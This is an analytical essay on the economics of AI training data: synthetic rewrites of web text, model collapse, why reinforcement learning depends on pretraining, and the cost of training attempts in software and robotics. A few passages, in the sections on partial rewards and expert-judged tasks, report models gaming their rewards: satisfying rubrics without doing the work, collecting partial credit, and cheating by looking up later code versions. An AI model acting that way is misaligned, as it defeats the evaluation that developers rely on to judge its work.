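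A smaller test supports this reading. It used DCLM, a filtered web corpus that trains better models than FineWeb-Edu when there are no rewrites. The best share of rewrites fell to about 8 percent and the estimated gain to 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.083 on FineWeb-Edu. Kang and colleagues also found a best share of about 30 percent, but they started from unfiltered web pages, where rewriting can do some of the cleaning that a filter would otherwise do. The best share is evidently not always about a third.

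### Results with only five billion tokens

A leading developer that has used up human text can't rely on a stronger model to rewrite it, because its own models are already among the strongest. Roberts and colleagues imitated this situation with 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and target models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each target model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass through the same tokens. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, they also showed each rewriter 7 million tokens of example rewrites from GLM-5.2, a far more capable outside model. These examples equal 0.14 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens, enough to teach the task but little else.

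They measured each compute budget by the number of passes through the seed text that it would allow. The largest allowed 24 passes, or 120 billion tokens of repeated text. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 0.13 with enough computation for three passes to 0.71 with enough for 24. Rewrites take more computation per token, so a share of 0.71 reduces the total to about 81 billion tokens. About 58 billion of those are rewrites and the other 24 billion are human text, or fewer than five passes. Earlier studies found that repetition starts to lose its value after about four passes, so the best mixture repeats human text while that is still effective and uses the remaining computation for rewrites.

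With 24 passes and no rewrites, the 3-billion-parameter model overfitted badly and ended at 1.51 bits per byte. Its best checkpoint during that run scored 1.24, while the best mixture reached about 1.16. At every model size, the best mixture also beat every run on human text alone. The human-text runs used settings scaled up from a reference run with far less repetition. Kim and colleagues greatly reduced overfitting by retuning such settings, so better tuning of the human-text runs might remove some of the mixture's advantage.

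The benefit of rewrites also depends on the test. They helped the 3-billion-parameter model with mathematics and code at every budget, but helped with question answering only when the budget exceeded six passes' worth of computation. The smallest model did best on question answering with human text alone at all budgets but one.

These gains came from rather poor rewriters. Outside models acting as judges preferred their output to SmolLM2's only an estimated 28 to 39 percent of the time. Some of the output was also wrong. For example, the 3-billion-parameter rewriter turned a page about children's sore throats into a table that listed removing the tonsils as a self-care step. The researchers did not measure how common such errors were. The loss still fell, but loss on general text does not detect false statements well, so a developer who wants a reliable model would need to check for them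 separately.

### Do the gains run out?

A widely repeated claim is that synthetic data stops helping at about 300 billion tokens. It comes from Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*. Their system, SynthLLM, takes mathematical web pages, extracts concepts from several of them, combines the concepts into new questions and has a model write the answers. They used these to train existing models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters further, then fitted the error rate on a mathematics test to this curve:

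Error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of synthetic tokens, and D_l represents what the model had already learned in pretraining. The largest training set had 4.5 billion tokens, so the figure of 300 billion is a 67-fold extrapolation. The curve has no sharp bend at 300 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it predicts an accuracy of 78.6 percent at 50 billion tokens, 81.6 at 300 billion and 83.2 at 4 trillion. It also predicts that the 3-billion-parameter model will overtake the larger one by 1 trillion tokens, which is a reason to distrust the curve at that scale. Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM*, a summary for general readers, presents the plateau as a finding and doesn't mention extrapolation. The experiments show diminishing returns in one subject, for models that had already finished pretraining, but they don't establish a limit of 300 billion tokens for synthetic data in general.

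A stronger challenge comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They treat a paraphrase as a fraction of a new token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Researchers estimated the value of each paraphrased or repeated token as a fraction of an original token, from 0 to 1. In models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, this fraction fell as they added more paraphrases, so the total benefit approached a ceiling. The ceiling was lower for larger models and for those with more original text per parameter. Their fitted constants imply that, at 20 original tokens per parameter, an unlimited supply of paraphrases is worth about 18 times the original text to a model with 50 million parameters, 0.7 times at 600 million and only 0.03 times at 7 billion. They conclude that paraphrasing becomes ineffective from 7 billion parameters, about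 12 times the size of the largest model they trained.

Yet rewrites helped Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, and both groups used the same rewriter and similar styles. The choice of test text probably explains much of the difference. Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out pages from their training corpus, Dolma-3, which already includes code and mathematics. On that test, human text from the same corpus is the best possible training data, and paraphrases can only make up for a shortage of it. Roberts and colleagues tested on many sources that FineWeb-Edu covers badly. There, a rewrite can help more than another page of FineWeb-Edu, which a law that caps η at 1 cannot represent.

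Both results can be true. A developer with a narrow corpus can gain a lot from synthetic data, even for a large model, if the model that rewrites the corpus was trained on a wide range of text. A developer that already has a broad corpus and no better model to rewrite it can expect to gain less, and nobody has yet tested how much less at the size of a leading model.

Training the rewriter specifically for this task may stretch existing text further. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) use reinforcement learning to reward a rewriter for text that is well written, faithful to the source, and useful at the current stage of training to the target model, which learns from the rewrites. When the target model stops improving, they train the rewriter again and produce a new set of rewrites. They gave target models of 400 million to 2 billion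 parameters a tenth of the text that the usual rule recommends, taken from DCLM. Their method yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the text did, where effective tokens are the amount of new human text that would have produced the same scores.

Rewriting DCLM added little in Roberts and colleagues' test, but that test compared rewrites with new human-written pages, while this one compared them with pages the model had already seen many times. At the two larger sizes, the method even beat training on an equal amount of new text. That advantage may come partly from outside the corpus, since the generators started from an existing model, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, and their rewards relied on other models and a separate set of instruction data.

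All these experiments with scarce text used very little text relative to model size. Yu and Xiong's models had two distinct tokens per parameter, and Roberts and colleagues' had two to nine. Epoch estimates that there are roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, enough to give even a model with 10 trillion parameters ten tokens per parameter. If paraphrases lose value as original text becomes more plentiful, as Qin and colleagues found, leading developers should expect smaller gains than these experiments showed until their models grow far larger.

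### Model collapse

For a time, many people expected training on synthetic text to ruin language models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each one trains on the previous one's output. Tramel writes that in this "model collapse", rare material disappears and the outputs become more and more alike.

The usual reply, from Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues in the same year, is that collapse depends on replacing human data. If developers keep the human data and add synthetic data to it, the errors stay bounded. A simpler problem shows why. Suppose each model only has to estimate a population's average height from n measurements, and individual heights have variance σ². The first estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. If the next model is fitted only to n heights generated from that estimate, its estimate contains the first error plus a new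 one of the same size. The error variance therefore grows with each generation, reaching kσ²/n after k generations.

Now suppose every generation keeps all the earlier data and adds n new heights. The k-th batch makes up 1/k of the pool, so it adds only σ²/(nk²) to the error variance. These additions total at most about 1.65σ²/n, however many generations follow. Real language models are far more complicated, but the example shows how the original data can keep later estimates from drifting.

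Developers who rewrite text normally keep the originals in the mixture, and each rewrite starts from a human document. Kang and colleagues looked for signs of model collapse after a single round of synthetic training. They found none with rewrites, but they did find some of the patterns expected from collapse with mixtures that contained synthetic textbooks written without a source. Their experiment can't show what happens after many rounds, especially as new web pages increasingly contain unlabelled model output. Roberts and colleagues used only web archives from before 2023 to reduce this contamination. A developer with an old copy of the web has some protection against collapse that a newcomer would struggle to obtain.

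### What rewriting cannot add

If rewriting only gets more out of existing text, it makes that text more valuable without telling a model anything new about the world. Information theory supports the second half of this. Let X be some fact about the world, S the source document, M the rewriter with everything it learned in training, and S′ the rewrite. The rewriter produces S′ from S and M, with some random choices along the way, so

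I(X; S′) ≤ I(X; S, M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A rewrite can't reveal more about X than the source and the rewriter already contained between them. Suppose that someone has published the solubility of a compound in water and nobody has measured it in alcohol. A thousand rewrites may help a model remember the published figure and connect it with other chemistry. The model might then guess the missing figure well, but someone would still have to measure it to find out whether the guess was right.

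The inequality doesn't limit how much a model learns from the existing text. The experiment with 5 billion tokens is the best evidence that ordinary training leaves much of the information in a text unused, because its rewriters had seen almost no other text. When SmolLM2 was the rewriter, it carried knowledge from 11 trillion other tokens, so part of the gain was a transfer from one body of text to another, though neither case involved new observations.

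Computer code is a partial exception. As Tramel points out, a developer can run a synthetic program to check it. The result may appear nowhere in the source text, although it is about what the program does and not about the physical world.

Rewriting existing text weakens the convergence view because language developers who run out of human text can still get new training tokens for a few dollars per billion, so their costs don't immediately rise to those of someone recording robots. But the supply of useful rewrites is limited. If Yu and Xiong's gains of 3.4 to 5.2 times carried over to the largest training sets, they would cover 16 to 22 months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. That is a very long extrapolation, since their largest corpus had 4 billion tokens. Developers who already train on trillions of rewritten tokens have also used some of the gain.

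Rewriting also helps most in domains that already have a lot of text. A roboticist can have a model restate every manual and repair guide on the web, but the rewrites won't contain force measurements that nobody recorded.

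## Why does reinforcement learning still depend on what a model learned from text?

Reinforcement learning still depends on what a model learned from text because the model needs some successes to learn from, and an untrained model almost never succeeds at a task set in words. Otherwise, experience might eventually replace human text. A scored attempt, unlike a rewrite, can add information that no existing document contained, and a developer can keep producing such attempts for as long as there is money for computation.

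### One training step

Many published experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from researchers at DeepSeek. The software gives the model a task, such as a competition problem in mathematics, and the model makes a group of G separate attempts at it. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A verifier gives each attempt a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of the group:

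A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ

Here A_i is the advantage of attempt i, r_i is its score, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If only one of 64 succeeds, its advantage is 7.9, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tasks just beyond a model's reach would extend its abilities most but are also the most likely to produce groups with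 no successes.

Switching to another algorithm doesn't remove the problem. The general rule behind this family of methods is

∇p = E[r ∇log π(y)]

where p is the success rate, π(y) is the probability that the model makes attempt y, and E is an average over attempts. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that increases a quantity fastest. Failed attempts have r = 0 and add nothing to the average, so without any successes there is no direction to follow.

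### How often a group is useful

All G attempts succeed with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group contains both outcomes, and so teaches the model something, is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Chance that a group of 64 is useful | Attempts per useful group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | almost 100% | 64 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 135 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | about 1,000 |
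| 1 in a million | 0.006% | about 1 million |

The developer pays for every attempt, including those in groups that turn out not to be useful. When p falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, a useful group therefore costs more than 7,000 times as much, even though the cost of each attempt stays the same.

Developers choose tasks with this in mind. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build RL environments. Several wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a success rate of 2 to 3 percent, between 73 and 86 percent of groups of 64 attempts are useful. Developers can also discard useless groups and sample more, as the DAPO algorithm does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025)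 reports that DAPO needs three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms.

Pretraining brings p into this range. For the smaller model in *Reading Without a Reader*, the fall in perplexity from about 63,000 to about 50 means the chance of producing a particular ten-token passage of ordinary text rose from about 1 in 10^48 to about 1 in 10^17. These figures show how much a model can improve before it succeeds at anything, but they are not estimates of p, since a task usually accepts many different answers and larger models predict text far better. Next-token prediction corrects the model at every token, even when its output is still useless, whereas pass-or-fail RL cannot improve it until an attempt succeeds.

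Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on a set of competition mathematics problems before any RL. It gave the right answer 9.9 percent of the time, and it solved 67.2 percent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. After pretraining on text, the model could therefore already produce correct answers for RL to reward on most of the problems.

### Why AlphaGo Zero needed no human games

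AlphaGo Zero started with a network that knew nothing about good play, but its success rate was close to one half from the first game because it played against itself. A random player wins about half its games against another random player, and as the player improves, so does the opponent. The chance that 64 evenly matched games all go the same way is about 1 in 10^19. A win-or-lose result also carries the most information when both outcomes are equally likely: one bit, compared with 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1 percent.

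Go's exact rules help too, because a program can score every game correctly and even random legal moves eventually lead to a finished game with a winner. A player has at most 362 options per turn, including a pass. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in a three-day training run, and the games required only computation. It also searched through possible continuations before each move. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network learned to imitate them.

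A mathematics problem, by contrast, does not get easier when the model is weak. Yue and colleagues add that language allows so many possible responses that RL from scratch would almost never find one that earns a reward. Pretraining solves this by steering the model towards sensible text. They suspect that it also confines the model to responses close to what it learned in pretraining, because those further away are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

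AlphaGo Zero also learned nothing except Go. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) contrast it with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which used less training computation but could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to the training data. The two systems also differed in design and training objective, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but no objective could have taught a network French from Go positions. The three work at Mechanize, which builds RL environments, and they use the example to argue that developers need much richer environments. The example also shows that a single body of data gave GPT-3 a starting point in thousands of activities.

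Self-play for language models can still depend on pretraining, even in recent methods described as needing no data. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets and solves programming puzzles. It proposes a short program with an input, and a computer runs the program to check that it works and to record the output. The model then has to predict the output, work out the input, or reconstruct the program from examples. It gets no reward for proposing puzzles that it always or never solves, which helps keep p away from zero and one, much as an equal opponent does in Go. The "zero" means that this training uses no human-written tasks or answers. The algorithm still requires a pretrained base model, because an untrained network could not write a working program to propose.

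### New abilities or better use of old ones

RL can only reinforce attempts the model already makes, so perhaps it never takes a model beyond what pretraining made possible. If so, running out of text would eventually limit the gains from RL too, however many environments developers built.

Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, on mathematics, code and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, 450 training steps raised pass@1 on the training problems from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to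 64.3 percent. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

With so many attempts, a model could easily reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. The researchers therefore removed problems that looked easy to guess and read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. They found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. They also found the same pattern in code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

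One reply was that the RL runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. They reported gains across a wide range of k, including on tasks where the original model failed every attempt. Others objected to the measure, because pass@k counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning behind it is bad.

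Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, then questioned whether the original models really overtake the RL-trained ones. Showing this convincingly requires statistical evidence that the RL-trained model is ahead at some small k and behind at some larger k. Among nine public RL-trained models, tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and only narrowly; it no longer did after correction for the number of comparisons. The limits distort the results because verifiers mark unfinished answers wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model hit the limit in 30.6 percent of its attempts, compared with 12.2 percent for its RL-trained version.

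*What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the statistical problem. It cites a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 as evidence that RL finds "essentially no problems" that the base model couldn't solve. The test had 30 problems, so the fall is a difference of one problem.

For a cleaner test, Yang gathered 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with one model's training set, allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer and made 128 attempts at each problem.

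| RL-trained model | Parameters | Lead over original at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

Only the two smaller models fell behind by a statistically reliable margin. The ProRL result is evidence against longer training as a general remedy, at least in mathematics, which pretraining covers well. It doesn't test the claims about puzzles that the original model couldn't solve. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports similar results for larger models. RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 across six benchmarks from 0.377 to 0.546 but left its average pass@64 unchanged at 0.774.

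The average losses are small, but results on individual problems can change greatly. The original model behind ProRL solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang found that 2 to 3 percent of the problems an original model had solved collapsed like the second one, usually because the RL-trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Many other hard problems became several times easier. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. If a model uses the same set of strategies for many problems, making one strategy more likely makes others less likely, including some that certain problems need.

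RL may have more room to add abilities on tasks with several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions require two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the RL-trained model solved five that the original never solved and lost one, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, it gained three and lost three. Its advantage over imitation is more persuasive. On the two-search questions, it solved nine that were missed by a copy trained on example solutions to the same 200 training questions, and missed only one that the copy solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL mainly improved how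 the model used what it found, by favouring strategies the original model already had.

### How much pretraining is enough?

These studies all start from models whose developers disclose little about the pretraining data, so nobody can tell whether a newly solved problem was new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by creating all the data themselves. They generated arithmetic word problems, controlled the number of operations in each, and pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step was right.

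In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in that range, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. RL therefore extended the model's abilities when the training tasks were slightly harder than those it had mastered. Most public mathematics benchmarks may be too familiar to the model to show this effect.

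Another experiment presented the same arithmetic in different settings, such as a story about animals in a zoo or one about teachers in a school, and varied how much the model had seen of one setting before RL. The researchers pretrained models on problems of every length in the first setting, but only on the simplest problems, with two operations, in the second. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. At 1 percent, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

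This is the most direct evidence that RL needs some relevant knowledge from pretraining, and it shows that a little basic knowledge can be enough. A likely explanation is that p in the unfamiliar setting was too low for groups to contain successes. But the models were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the 1 percent threshold is unlikely to apply to a frontier model. Still, a modest amount of simple text on a subject may be enough to make RL in that subject possible.

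### Other ways to get started

Developers can also change the tasks or the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, and only 6 percent of groups of 64 attempts are useful. If training starts with the first five steps already done, the success rate rises to about 3 percent and 87 percent of groups are useful. Once the model masters the second half, the developer can move the starting point back. This is one form of curriculum, a sequence of tasks from easier to harder. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, since the model may start learning from the first kind as it improves on the others.

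Partial rewards let a model learn even when every attempt fails, because attempts that make more progress score higher. They don't raise p directly. Zhang and colleagues combined a score for the final answer with a score for the share of correct steps, and pass@1 on harder problems improved by 4 to 5 percent. They could check every step because they had generated the problems from known solutions. Where steps can't be checked this way, someone has to decide what counts as progress, and the model may learn to collect partial credit without ever finishing the task.

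Demonstrations raise p by showing the model a success. Cai and colleagues combined them with a curriculum. They measured which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts, then had a stronger model write solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve. They trained the model on those solutions before applying RL, and ran three rounds of this with each of five models. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, the new versions solved 226.

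However, the baseline scores in that study look suspiciously low. One starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 0 percent on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7 percent with 256. DeepSeek reports about 86 percent for the same model with one attempt. A tight limit on answer length could explain this gap, in which case some of the measured improvement might come from learning to finish within the limit. The approach is still plausible, because Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised a model's whole pass@k curve, which RL had not done.

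A leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so its demonstrations must come from human experts or from its own model's rare successes. In robotics, people can supply the demonstrations, as in the earlier hammering experiment, so robots can start RL without a stock of text. But a demonstration of hammering raises p for hammering and perhaps a few related skills, while pretraining on the web raised p for an enormous number of written tasks.

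### Does the head start fade as RL grows?

If each round of RL makes harder tasks learnable, text might matter only for the first few rounds. A model that has learned to fix small bugs can attempt larger ones, and its success rate on those depends on its earlier practice as well as on pretraining. After enough rounds, most of its skill could come from experience. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives some support to this view, arguing that more RL has made tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of extra computation per task. It also notes that RL was still a small share of total training cost when OpenAI developed o1 and o3, its early reasoning models. The public studies of pass@k mostly use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and modest RL runs, so they may understate what a frontier developer can achieve by spending much more.

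Language's head start may last partly because even a model that has practised programming for a long time still needs a first success in accounting or organic chemistry. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that practice in one setting doesn't provide that success when pretraining barely covered the other. General skills such as checking one's work may carry over and reduce this problem, but they are mostly skills of reasoning in words. Epoch AI attributes much of the gain from RL to longer outputs, including written reasoning and use of software tools. The model can produce such outputs because it was pretrained on text.

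A model probably relies less on what it learned from text as it gets more practice in a subject, and more again whenever developers move it to a new one. This favours language as long as developers keep adding subjects that people have written about. Text helps less with tasks that depend on details nobody wrote down.

Experience can also add to the stock of training data. Barber and Denain report that developers save successful attempts and use them as training examples for later models, often in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. If a success took thousands of attempts to find, training on a few thousand more tokens can then raise p for every later model. Human writing would make up a shrinking share of these models' training data, while the total amount of usable data in language continued to grow.

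## Does a new unit of training experience cost the same in language tasks and in the physical world?

The strong form of the convergence view is a claim about prices. Checking it requires a unit of training experience that language, robotics and laboratory science share. One such unit is a scored attempt, in which a model tries to fix code, pour a coffee or improve a chemical reaction, and a program or a person judges the result.

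### The parts of the price

The cost of a scored attempt has four parts:

Cost per attempt = T/n + a + v + r

T is the cost of designing the task, including any software or physical set-up it needs, and n is the number of attempts this cost is spread over. Each attempt costs a to run, v to check and r to reset, which means putting everything back for the next attempt.

For a programming task, T is the cost of having an engineer pick a bug and write tests for it, a is the cost of the computation that produces the model's tokens, and v is the cost of running the tests. Resetting means opening a fresh copy of the program. For loading a dishwasher, T is the cost of a kitchen and some crockery, a is the cost of the robot's time, and v is the cost of having somebody look at the result. Resetting means having somebody take the dishes out again.

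The formula includes the cost of every attempt, whether or not the model learns from it, so a low success rate further raises the cost of learning.

### Programming and office software

A single task usually cost between $200 and $2,000 in January 2026, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed. Some very complex software tasks cost $20,000, but those were rare.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that each task is attempted 64 times per training run and used in five runs, or 320 attempts in all. A $1,000 task therefore adds about $3 to the cost of each attempt. They sell RL environments at Mechanize, so they gain if developers spend more on tasks.

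They also estimate the cost of running an attempt. In August 2025, an attempt at a difficult task took about 100,000 tokens, and xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, its model at the time. Running an attempt therefore cost $1.50, which brought the total to about $4.60. Erdil and colleagues expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, which would raise the running cost to $7.50 and the total to about $10.60.

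That year has passed, so the longer attempt is the better guide to current costs, although the token price is still from 2025. Prices differ between models, and for an attempt that uses 500,000 tokens, each $10 increase in the price per million tokens adds $5 to the cost. The $15 is the price a customer pays. Erdil and colleagues use it because a developer could have sold the same computing time, but the developer's own cost is probably lower.

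Checking a model's work and resetting the environment add very little to the cost of a language task. A test suite often runs in seconds or minutes on an ordinary processor, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers can run more than 10,000 copies of a coding environment at once.

Some tasks need a larger environment, such as a working copy of a shopping website for the model to click through. These copies cost about $20,000 each, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. If 200 tasks share a copy and each is attempted 320 times, the shopping website adds 31 cents to the cost of each attempt and the Slack copy adds $4.70. OpenAI has bought hundreds of such websites, according to Kourabi and Patel, and can reuse them for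 later models, which further lowers the cost per attempt. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, because the seller can't sell the same copy to other customers.

Programming tasks can be much cheaper than this, because people have already written so much code. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated system called SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program, often with a discussion and tests attached). It kept those that met several conditions, including that the tests failed before the change and passed afterwards, which left 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, to train its V3.2 model. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, programmers merge about 500 million public pull requests a year. If one in 2,000 were suitable, they would supply 250,000 tasks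 a year. In programming, existing code makes new training tasks cheaper, which supports the head-start view.

Erdil and colleagues argue that when a developer spends $2,400 on computation for every task, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on the task itself and have the model learn less. Their business depends on this argument, but some of Barber and Denain's interviewees describe the same problem. One complained of buggy website copies that were useless for training. Others described models that cheated, for example by looking up later versions of the program they were supposed to fix.

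At these prices, computation costs more than task design. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for a million tasks at $1,000 each. They put OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development in 2026 at about $19 billion.

### Work that an expert has to judge

No test suite can check whether a legal memo is sound or a slide presentation is persuasive. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, experts compare the model's work with a professional's and judge which is better.

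Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check one attempt. Each check then costs $25, several times as much as everything else. A group of 64 attempts takes 16 hours to check, and checking 320 attempts costs $8,000. The model can produce all its attempts at the same time, but training has to wait for the expert to check them.

Developers reduce this cost with rubrics, lists of criteria that another model can apply. This moves the expert's work from v to T. Two hours spent writing a rubric cost $200, or about 63 cents for each of 320 attempts. But the model being trained may learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the job well, which researchers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, and one founder said that checking for it took many rounds of revision.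 One founder also said that finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work.

Language tasks therefore differ greatly in cost. An attempt that an expert must read costs about $30, even if the rest of the process is as cheap as in programming.

### Robot data by the attempt

Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains that a model learns from teleoperation by predicting the robot's next movement from one moment of a recording, and the training program compares that prediction with the actual movement. Making those recordings involves most of the costs at once.

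The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, an operator at the data company Encord, who steers a pair of mechanical arms to pour coffee into a mug. He then checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times a day. His wages cover the time he spends checking and resetting as well as pouring.

Recording one robot demonstration of a tabletop task in the United States costs roughly 65 cents to $3.50 in labour, based on figures from companies that sell robot equipment and data. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters* puts operators' pay at $20 to $50 an hour, plus 30 to 40 percent for benefits and taxes, for a total of $26 to $70. An experienced operator completes 20 to 40 successful demonstrations in an hour, according to Claru's *Teleoperation Training Data*.

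Robotics Center's *Why Cost Tracking Matters* adds 18 cents per demonstration for wear on an $8,000 robot arm, or $1.12 for a $50,000 one, assuming 40 demonstrations a day. Storing the video for a year adds about 48 cents. The total is roughly $1 to $5 per demonstration. Cameras, a workbench and any safety barriers cost another $1,500 to $15,500 per station, or at most $1.55 per demonstration if the station produces 10,000.

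By this measure, a robot demonstration costs no more than an attempt at a programming task, and may cost less. But the two contain very different amounts of work. A programming attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a robot demonstration may consist of moving one object from one place to another.

An attempt that the robot makes by itself may take less human labor, because one person might supervise several machines, but the machine's time still costs money. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that one public filing implies a real cost of about $51 an hour for a robot working a single shift. At 30 attempts an hour, that is $1.70 per attempt, before the cost of resetting the scene. A second shift would spread the purchase price over more attempts.

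### Robot data by the hour

Buyers usually pay for robot data by the hour. Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), from the newsletter Inside China's Machine, puts the price in China at 500 to 1,000 yuan, or about $70 to $140 at seven yuan to the dollar. It also asks whether Chinese suppliers can cover their costs at that price.

Whether new training data costs more in the physical world than in language tasks depends on how much usable data a robot produces in a day. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, published a dataset of about one million recordings totalling 2,976 hours, an average of 10.7 seconds each. A reporter who visited its data centre saw one station produce about 200 recordings in a day, or 36 minutes of data at that average length. But the whole centre had produced about a million recordings in nine months. Averaged over 100 robots, that is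 only 6.6 minutes per robot per day.

| | Busy station | Average for the whole centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable data per robot per day | 36 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Operator's wages per usable hour | 265–416 yuan | 1,431–2,244 yuan |
| Robot's loss of value per usable hour | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
| Total per usable hour | 740–890 yuan | 3,990–4,800 yuan |
| Total in dollars | $105–$127 | $570–$690 |

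These totals exclude buildings, labelling and quality control, so even the busy station would have difficulty making a profit. The figures for the whole centre are less certain because they rely on press reports, and because the nine months include the period just after the centre opened, when it probably had fewer robots. The newsletter also assumes that a humanoid robot costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years.

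An older project suggests that low output is common, though. According to the newsletter, 13 robots at Google DeepMind took 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations. If these were as long as AgiBot's, each robot produced about three and a half minutes of data a day. However, this was a research project that wasn't trying to maximize output.

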